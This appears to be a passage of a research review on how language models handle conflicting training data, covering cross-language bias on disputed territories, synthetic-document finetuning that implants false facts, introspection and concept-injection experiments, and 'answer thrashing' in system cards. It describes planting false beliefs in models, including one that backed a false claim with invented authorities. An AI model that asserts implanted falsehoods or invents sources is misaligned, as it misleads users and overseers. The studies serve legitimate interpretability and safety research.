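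A model can also be consistent because it has learned only one side's view. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model supported Korea in East Asian disputes even when the questions were in other languages. It would do well on a test of whether answers stay the same across languages, but it might understand those disputes less well than a model whose answers vary.

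### A split belief or a suitable answer

GPT-4's answers about Crimea show that a change of answer can be misleading. In Russian, GPT-4 chose Russia and noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim. In Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that Russia's annexation was illegal. A score based only on the chosen country counts this as a contradiction, but the full answers describe much the same situation, in which Russia controls the peninsula and most countries regard it as Ukrainian. The instructions required one country, although "a territory of" can refer to control or to legal ownership.

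The answers about the Golan Heights are harder to excuse. One prompt told GPT-4 to state the territory's main religion and language before choosing a country. Prompted in Hebrew, it gave Judaism and Hebrew, then chose Israel. Prompted in Arabic, it gave Islam and Arabic, then chose Syria. The population is about evenly divided between Hebrew and Arabic speakers, and many of the Arabic speakers are Druze, whose religion is separate from Islam. The language most people speak in a place doesn't depend on who is asking, though it can be reasonable to emphasise different things for different readers. Either GPT-4 retrieved different facts in the two languages, or it selected facts to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

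The peacekeeper instruction reduced the bias by about half, mostly because GPT-4 named the controlling country more often in its rivals' languages. So in some cases it had the information in those languages but hadn't used it. This could mean that GPT-4 adapts its answer to its audience, or that it stores two answers and the instruction made one of them easier to retrieve.

Further tests could vary the language and the audience separately. In Guey and colleagues' experiment, the models replied in the language of the question 99% of the time, so asking in Russian changed both the language of the answer and the apparent reader. Guey and colleagues suggest changing the question's language while keeping the answer's fixed. Researchers could also ask in Russian on behalf of an American museum. If Popov's advantage then disappeared, the models had probably been adapting to a Russian reader.

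### Training a model on a falsehood

Nobody outside the companies that made these models knows how much each one read about Crimea or Popov. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues controlled the conflict themselves, using synthetic document finetuning. For each of 24 false claims, of four types, they trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot, on 40,000 generated documents that assumed the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. If the claim contradicts what the model learned earlier, its later training conflicts with its earlier training.

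| Type of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
| Event before they end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
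| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

The researchers first tested whether a model used a false claim from its training in tasks that didn't mention the claim. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models used most of the false claims in tasks like these, but they used the egregious ones less reliably.

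Next, the researchers challenged the beliefs. They told the model that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. The beliefs mostly survived, except for some of the egregious claims, and the model often argued back. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3 32B, which was trained to reason at length before answering, changed sides partway through in at most about 10% of cases.

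Qwen3 still had its earlier knowledge, at least about cakes. In one long piece of reasoning, it wrote that 350°F was the common advice but chose 450°F anyway. So it had both answers available and compared them, though it reached the wrong conclusion. Across all 24 claims, implanting worked best for those to which the original model had assigned higher probability. This fits a model that weighs new text against old, but sceptics who think the model holds rival answers of different strengths would expect the same result.

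Truth probes trained on ordinary facts classified most of the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, again with the egregious claims as the main exception. A stricter test looked for any direction in a smaller model's activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, and found one that worked for most of the falsehoods. The direction failed on all the claims about events after the training data end and on three of the five about earlier events. But picking out a falsehood with a probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. This probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed, perhaps because the synthetic documents used more words that express surprise.

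All the synthetic documents were in English, but the model gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. If models kept a separate store of facts for each language, a claim in English documents shouldn't have spread so completely. Popov's advantage in Russian therefore probably doesn't come from a separate Russian store. The model may have learned both answers, with Russian as one of several cues for Popov.

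When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to credit famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, belief in the claims stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests. Models did learn more from reliable tags or newspapers in other experiments, but those sources disagreed with each other or had records that differed in accuracy. Here, 40,000 documents all made the same claim, and a source's reputation may add little to that much repetition.

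An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained the model on conversations that told it to pretend the claim was true, it no longer asserted the claim once they removed the instruction. The model seems to have learned the claim as part of a role. This supports the view that a model can keep incompatible answers separate by associating them with different speakers.

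### Gravity as an inverse-cube law

One model gave inconsistent answers about the false law of gravity. Under that law, the force falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth, instead of a quarter as in Newton's inverse-square law. After training on the synthetic documents, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a text that stated the law and asked what was false, it could identify the law as the error.

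The second request implies that the text contains a mistake, but that hint can't explain the whole result, since the same request usually didn't lead the model to identify the less absurd claims as false. More likely, the weights contained both laws. The model needed a formula to solve a physics problem, and its most recent training had supplied one. Looking for an error meant comparing the text with whatever else it had learned, including many earlier training texts that describe gravity as following an inverse-square law.

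One could test whether the model ever connects the two laws by asking about planets. In a circular orbit of radius *r*, a planet moving at speed *v* has an acceleration of *v*²/*r* towards the Sun, which gravity has to supply. If gravity falls with the *n*th power of the distance, then *v*²/*r* is proportional to 1/*r*ⁿ. A year lasts *T* = 2π*r*/*v*, which gives

*T*² ∝ *r*ⁿ⁺¹.

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. With *n* = 2, its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years. With *n* = 3, it should last 5.2², or about 27. Astronomy books say it lasts about 12.

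The model might calculate an orbital period of 27 years for Jupiter in a physics problem, but answer 12 when asked directly how long Jupiter's year is. If it gave both answers in one conversation without remarking on the difference, that would suggest it doesn't connect the old physics with the new. Treating Jupiter's actual year as evidence against the inverse-cube law would be a better sign. The synthetic documents described a detailed world in which the law was true, so a fair test would have to use a consequence they didn't cover.

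### Beliefs that depend on the prompt

Slocum and colleagues also put false claims in the prompt, without further training. The model then applied them to many related tasks, as it did after training, but often gave them up when another model challenged it.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make beliefs from a prompt behave like beliefs from training. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims, and put each document's claim in a labelled slot in the prompt. They then filled the slot with claims the model hadn't trained on. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, responses met this standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

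These beliefs were still weaker than those produced by training a model on documents about a single claim. The model that relied on the slot was more likely to give in when a user said twice that reliable sources disagreed.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a more accurate relative of the logit lens. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up in the middle layers. In the original model, a false claim in the slot made these words more prominent. In the retrained model, they were no more prominent for false claims than for true ones, so it apparently didn't represent the false claims as false. However, the lens could have missed a conflict signal that wasn't connected to those words.

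The retrained model is close to a deliberately created case of split belief. Sutradhar and Roger chose training settings at which the model asserted a false claim when the slot contained it and gave its original answer when there was no slot. The same weights could therefore produce either answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In one example, the model supported the false claim with invented authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. Asking a question in Russian may similarly cue the answer "Popov", though much more weakly.

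### People with inconsistent beliefs

People hold contradictory beliefs too. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis hadn't used them all at once. He says his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he decided that both the street and the railway ran from northeast to southwest.

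Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He describes a belief state by the possible situations it leaves open, which implies that anyone who believes something also believes everything that follows from it. Stalnaker avoids this problem by allowing one person to have several separate belief states. If a conclusion requires information from two of them, the person won't reach it until she combines them. On this account, much reasoning consists of combining things one already believes.

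Andy Egan (2008) argues in *Seeing and Believing* that fragmentation can be an advantage. Suppose a creature automatically believes whatever its senses present, and can check it only afterwards. If all its beliefs formed one system, an illusion could displace the beliefs that would have exposed it. With separate fragments, some of those beliefs survive. Next-token training has a similar weakness, because it shifts the weights towards each document's claims without checking them first. If the inverse-cube law had replaced everything the model had learned about gravity, the model couldn't have recognised the error in the text.

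Inconsistent answers alone therefore don't show that a model fails to understand a dispute. Even an interpretationist could attribute fragmented beliefs to it, provided that the context made its answers predictable. But Lewis's story suggests that failing to see a conflict between beliefs when considering them together would count against understanding. Lewis gave up two of his three beliefs as soon as he considered them together. If he had seen no need to change any of them, we would doubt that he understood what "parallel" means.

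### When both claims are in view

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) prompted three models with web pages that disagreed about a subject and asked for a three-paragraph report. They split each report into single claims and compared every claim with every page. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. If some pages credited Marconi with inventing radio and others credited Popov, "Marconi invented radio" would be conflicted. "Many sources credit Marconi, but Russian ones credit Popov" wouldn't be, because a page counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it.

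Between 50% and 56% of the claims were conflicted, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling the models to hedge made little difference, and detailed rules about naming sources and pointing out conflicts didn't reliably help. The measure probably makes the reports look worse than they were, because splitting a balanced sentence about two sources' views into two claims can make each half look one-sided. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed rules didn't help more.

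Models do much better when their only task is to find the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash, judging one page at a time, correctly determined whether a claim was conflicted in 93% of 2,293 cases, and other leading models also did well. More than half of the errors the researchers examined came from wrong labels in the data. Current models can therefore detect that two documents conflict, the most basic of the four requirements for understanding a dispute, but they often don't use this ability when they write.

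Pointing out a conflict to a model can improve its answers. Liu and colleagues had four models use search results to answer multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. Each model then received a description of the conflicts in those results and answered again. On questions with conflicting results, the second attempt corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of the right ones wrong. Some of the gain may come from answering twice. In one case where the second answer was worse, a model had correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, but changed its answer because several official-looking pages said that chewing it was illegal.

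The answers to the BorderLines questions also became more consistent when the prompt contained more than one side. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a 2025 experiment with Wikipedia pages found that models' answers were most consistent across languages when they were given pages in several languages, while pages in a single language increased the bias. In *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), GPT-4o's answers became more consistent when it had to argue through the documents before choosing a country.

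These improvements last only as long as the conversation. Lewis changed his mind for good, but a chatbot's weights usually stay the same, so the next user may get the old answer. Akyürek and colleagues made such changes permanent by having a model check its own claims and then training it on the results. The model generates statements that follow from a claim or contradict it, rates the probability that each is true, and finds the most probable combination without contradictions.

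Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to "Marconi sent the first radio message" and 60% to "Popov sent the first radio message". When these are multiplied, the most likely combination is that both claims are true, at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, but the procedure rules this out as a contradiction. Marconi alone gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, Popov alone gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and neither gets 0.12. The model then trains on the claim about Marconi. When Llama 2 7B generated the claims itself, this procedure raised its accuracy on a set of factual statements from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that removes contradictions, accuracy reached 77.5%, so comparing the statements with each other accounted for about half of the gain.

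The result shows that even a small model from 2023 could use relations between claims to correct some of its own errors. For a real dispute, though, the procedure might make the model consistent by training it to drop Popov's claim altogether. It would be better for the model to learn that some Russian accounts credit Popov with the first message and that historians disagree about the evidence.

Lewis's experience suggests a test. Suppose a model says in Russian that Popov sent the first radio message and in English that Marconi did. A researcher could put both answers in one prompt and ask for a museum timeline, without mentioning that they conflict. A model that understood the dispute might choose one man and note the rival claim, or mark the entry as disputed. The rest of the timeline should fit its choice. If it chose Marconi, for example, it shouldn't date the first message to March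 1896, when Popov is supposed to have sent his. If a model listed both men as first, and made the same mistake with invented disputes, the fact that people also keep conflicting beliefs apart wouldn't excuse it, because it would have failed to connect claims that were right next to each other.

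## Whether models can report a conflict from the inside

The museum test gives the model both answers. A simpler test would be to ask the model whether its training text disagreed about who sent the first radio message. A "yes" would be weak evidence, because the model could have copied it from articles about the dispute. The model could also be right about many disputes just by often writing "accounts differ", which is safe to write about almost any historical event.

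A model's report of a conflict would be better evidence if it were introspective, meaning caused by the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for this, which can be applied to a model that reports holding two answers, "Marconi" and "Popov", to the question of who invented radio. First, the report must be accurate, so the model must hold both answers. Second, it must be grounded, so it would change if the model lost one of them. Third, its cause must be internal, which excludes a model that notices the disagreement by rereading its own text. Fourth, the model's activations must represent the fact that it holds two answers, and not just contain a tendency to say "Popov". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models ever meet the fourth condition.

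In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for introspection. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he correctly says he has a fever, he hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have said the same. In their view, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same computation or less. An outsider can ask a model twenty times who invented radio and count how often each name comes up, but that takes much more computation than asking one question.

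### A test with invented people

Testing a model on invented facts would rule out the possibility that it is repeating commentary from its training data. Suppose a model trains on two biographies of each of 300 invented people. For 100 people the two biographies give the same birthplace, for another 100 they give different birthplaces, and for the remaining 100 neither mentions a birthplace. No text comments on the differences. A tester then asks the model, for each person, whether it has learned conflicting birthplaces, and allows only a one-word answer. The limit prevents the model from writing out two towns and then comparing them.

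If the model answered yes for 80 of the people with a conflict and for 10 in each of the other groups, its answers would track conflict. If it answered yes just as often for people with no recorded birthplace, its answers would only reflect uncertainty. Researchers could also suppress the attention heads that retrieve one of the two towns, as Pham and colleagues did with universities, and check whether the answer changed to no.

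Even a good score might reflect what the biographies say more than what the model has stored. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) doesn't count a fact as introspective if a stronger model could report it after being given the first model's training data. A second model trained on the same biographies could learn that they conflict. A test could separate reports about the texts from reports about the model by giving some people one birthplace in fifty documents and a different birthplace in one. If the rare answer left no trace in the weights, a model reporting on its own state should say that it holds only one answer, even though the texts disagree.

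Models can learn to report some facts about their training, such as the stage at which they learned an alias, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues had to train a model to do this. The main experiments on introspection test simpler abilities than reporting a conflict, starting with whether a model can predict its own answers.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models about their own hypothetical answers, such as what the second letter of their output would be if they completed a given sentence. The models had to reply without written reasoning. They did poorly at first, so the researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The researchers also trained other models on the same examples to see whether they could predict that model's behaviour as well as it could itself.

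Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new kinds of task, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving noticeably after about 10,000.

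The result closest to training-data conflicts concerns how well a model can predict the whole distribution of its answers. If a model answers Marconi 60 percent of the time, Popov 25 percent and Tesla 15 percent, it should predict that the second letter of its answer will be *a*, *o* or *e* with those same probabilities. Binder and colleagues ran this kind of test with the names of animals. Training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so the model must have got the other probabilities elsewhere. The researchers suggest that it simulates its answer internally and then works out the second letter. Llama's predictions of other properties improved less.

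A model with this ability could report that it gives several names for the inventor of radio. But it could report the same about the Brandt coupling, the imaginary device whose inventor it can only guess, so it would be reporting only its uncertainty and not a dispute in its training data.

The model's predictions of its own behaviour also changed when the behaviour did, which is some evidence that they are grounded in that behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. When GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

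Llama lost this advantage when predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour were 76.5% accurate. This question matters more for disputes because how easily a model gives up an answer is presumably related to how firmly it holds it. The models also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character of a story they would write.

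### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model might predict its own behavior better than other models do just because they differ from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by testing 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. They measured which of two nearly identical sentences each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

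The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Most of the models judged grammar well whether tested by their replies or their probabilities, so they understood the question. But even within one model, the two methods agreed only weakly (about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The experiment suggests that models use partly different knowledge to write sentences and to judge them. If the same is true of disputes, a model might describe the radio controversy using what it learned from commentary, while other knowledge determines whether it answers "Marconi" or "Popov".

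Song, Lederman and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was high or low. Whatever the actual setting, the models nearly always said high after a request for a "crazy" sentence, and they said low after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models'. The test is somewhat unfair, because software applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities, so the model can only infer the setting from the text it has already written.

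Binder and colleagues' models also did badly until they had special training, so these negative results don't refute their findings. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own behaviour, although success on one task doesn't automatically carry over to others. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

The test with invented people would be stricter if it used two copies of one model. Both copies could train on biographies of the same 200 people. One copy's training data would give conflicting birthplaces for the first hundred people, and the other's would do so for the second hundred. Researchers would then ask each copy which people's birthplaces it had conflicting answers for. The copies would be about as similar as two models can be, but their correct answers would be opposite, so similarity alone couldn't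 explain success.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey took a more direct approach by changing models' activations. To represent a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that Lindsey could add to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers might inject thoughts this way and asked whether the model detected one.

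Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result.

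Later experiments suggest that detecting an injection and naming it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. When it named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had some access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then makes up a concept.

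Some of those detections are doubtful. At one of the more convincing settings, injections also made Qwen say in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these nonsensical claims, so there seems to be a real effect too.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the process in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of features in the later layers makes the model answer that it detects nothing. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress this default "no". So something in the model responds when its activations don't fit the conversation. This is a kind of conflict detection, but probably not the kind needed to notice a dispute over who invented radio. The concept of bread is out of place in a conversation about experiments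 on neural networks, but Marconi and Popov both belong in an answer about radio, so a mechanism that detects out-of-place concepts could easily miss the conflict between them.

The ability to detect an injection depends heavily on later training. Before chatbot training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. But chatbot training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

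A model's denial can be wrong even when its activations contain the relevant information. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that a concept had been injected into its activations during earlier text, although the logit lens showed signs of the injection that faded in the last layers. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and false alarms by 0.6 percentage points. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, but its answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of about 3.2 for perfect identification. In the test with invented people, a model that said "no conflict" about everyone might only be giving its default answer, so researchers would have to check its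 activations too.

### Calculating 24 and writing 48

Injected concepts are artificial, but Anthropic has also documented a conflict that arose by itself in training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the results of tests on the model, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model goes back and forth between two answers while it reasons. In one example, the model is calculating the area of a triangle and reaches the equation −½*S* = −12, which gives *S* = 24. It solves this correctly several times but keeps writing that the answer is 48. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," then that a demon has possessed it, and later that its fingers are possessed. Its final answer derives 24 again and then gives the area as 48.

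Anthropic traced the number to a wrong answer key for this problem in reinforcement learning, which had given the model a higher reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic then analysed which features contributed to the output and found one that promotes the answer "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem, before it had calculated anything. A second tool, which describes activations in words, produced a description of a classic geometry problem with 48 as the standard answer. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer while keeping its ability to do the algebra.

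The triangle case is close to a training-data conflict, although one side is a reward and not a text, because two parts of training supported incompatible answers to the same question and both had a lasting effect on the weights. It also resembles the case of the inverse-cube law of gravity, which Slocum and colleagues' model used in physics problems but could identify as an error. In the triangle case, however, both answers appear within a single piece of reasoning.

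Thrashing is rare. In its later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that it occurred in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. The company didn't see it in trial use of Opus 4.6 outside training. The Mythos Preview card also reports that the model sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where there was no wrong answer key to blame, so the cause may be any memorised sequence strong enough to override what the model would otherwise write.

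### Recognising a conflict or only showing one

A model with no grasp of the conflict could still alternate between 24 and 48. The comments in between are better evidence of understanding, because in them the model treats the two numbers as incompatible and one of them as a mistake. In that sense it does recognise a conflict. But by then both numbers were in its own text, so it may have found the conflict by reading that text, as anyone else could. To test this, researchers could give the unfinished transcript to a different model and ask what was going wrong. If the second model also said that the writer kept putting 48 by accident, that would show that a model could make the comment without special access to the first model's activations.

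When a model says it did something by accident, that answer might still draw on its internal state. In another experiment, Lindsey replaced Claude's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the reply, didn't have the same effect. So Claude seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by checking its earlier activations.

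Opus 4.6 disowned the number 48, even though a feature promoting 48 was active from the start. By that test, one might have expected the model to accept 48 as intended, though the comparison is loose because Lindsey tested single words in older Claude models. Perhaps the model's written calculation outweighed the earlier signal, or perhaps the check uses other features or layers. Researchers could test the first explanation by deleting the calculation from the transcript and asking the model whether it had meant to write 48.

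The model's account of the cause is much worse than its account of the error. It attributes the error to a demon and fingers, and never mentions that the model might have memorised the answer. The model can detect that the answers conflict and recognise that redoing the algebra should settle the matter, but it doesn't identify where the 48 comes from. In a later interview, one instance of Opus 4.6 gave a better explanation, that something outside the model's reasoning was overriding its computation. However, Anthropic had shown some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card, so this may again be copied commentary.

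Activations also change in other ways during thrashing, though not necessarily because of the conflict. In Opus 4.6, one feature linked to panic was active during thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Another feature active during thrashing was linked to admitting slips such as typing errors. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the activations over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and fell when it recovered. This timing would fit a response to repeated failure as well as it fits a response to conflict. Mythos Preview also showed signs of frustration when a tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, although that case involved no rival answers.

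Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case that comes closer to weighing two answers. The model found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It changed its mind 30 times and wrote a lot in capitals, but it also gave reasons. It argued for 2/5 because that reading used more of the problem's details, and for 1/3 because that reading made the problem better defined. It therefore had some idea of why the answers differed, which the model with the triangle lacked. However, its reasons came from the wording of the problem, and nothing in the example suggests that it was reporting a disagreement it had learned in training.

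### When the disputed subject is the model itself

Training text also contains conflicting claims about whether AI systems have experiences. Philosophers such as Searle deny that a program understands anything, while many science fiction stories depict machines that suffer. Binder and colleagues hope that introspective models could one day tell us whether they have feelings or desires, and so whether they deserve moral consideration. Two of them, Ethan Perez and Robert Long, wrote about this use of self-reports in 2023. Such self-reports are informative only if a model's answer depends on its own states and not on which view it learned more from.

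Training clearly shapes models' current answers about themselves. Mythos Preview often said that it didn't know whether its contentment was real or a trained imitation. When Anthropic traced such statements to the training data, it often found documents about Claude's character, particularly ones on uncertainty about consciousness. Anthropic's document setting out its intentions for Claude also calls Claude's moral status uncertain. Expressing uncertainty may well be right, since nobody knows, but a model that had learned this from those documents would say the same whether or not it had experiences. Opus 5 similarly says that it can't fully separate real disagreement with the intentions document from having been trained to voice disagreement.

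The injection experiments suggest that this dispute affects other self-reports too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put a document in the prompt that took one side of it, and this made the model report injected concepts that it would otherwise have denied. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly reports that training models on answers that affirmed having thoughts substantially increased correct detections. Researchers could check these reports because they knew what they had injected. They have no such check for experience, so if the same training made a model more likely to say that it suffers, they couldn't tell whether its reports had become more accurate.
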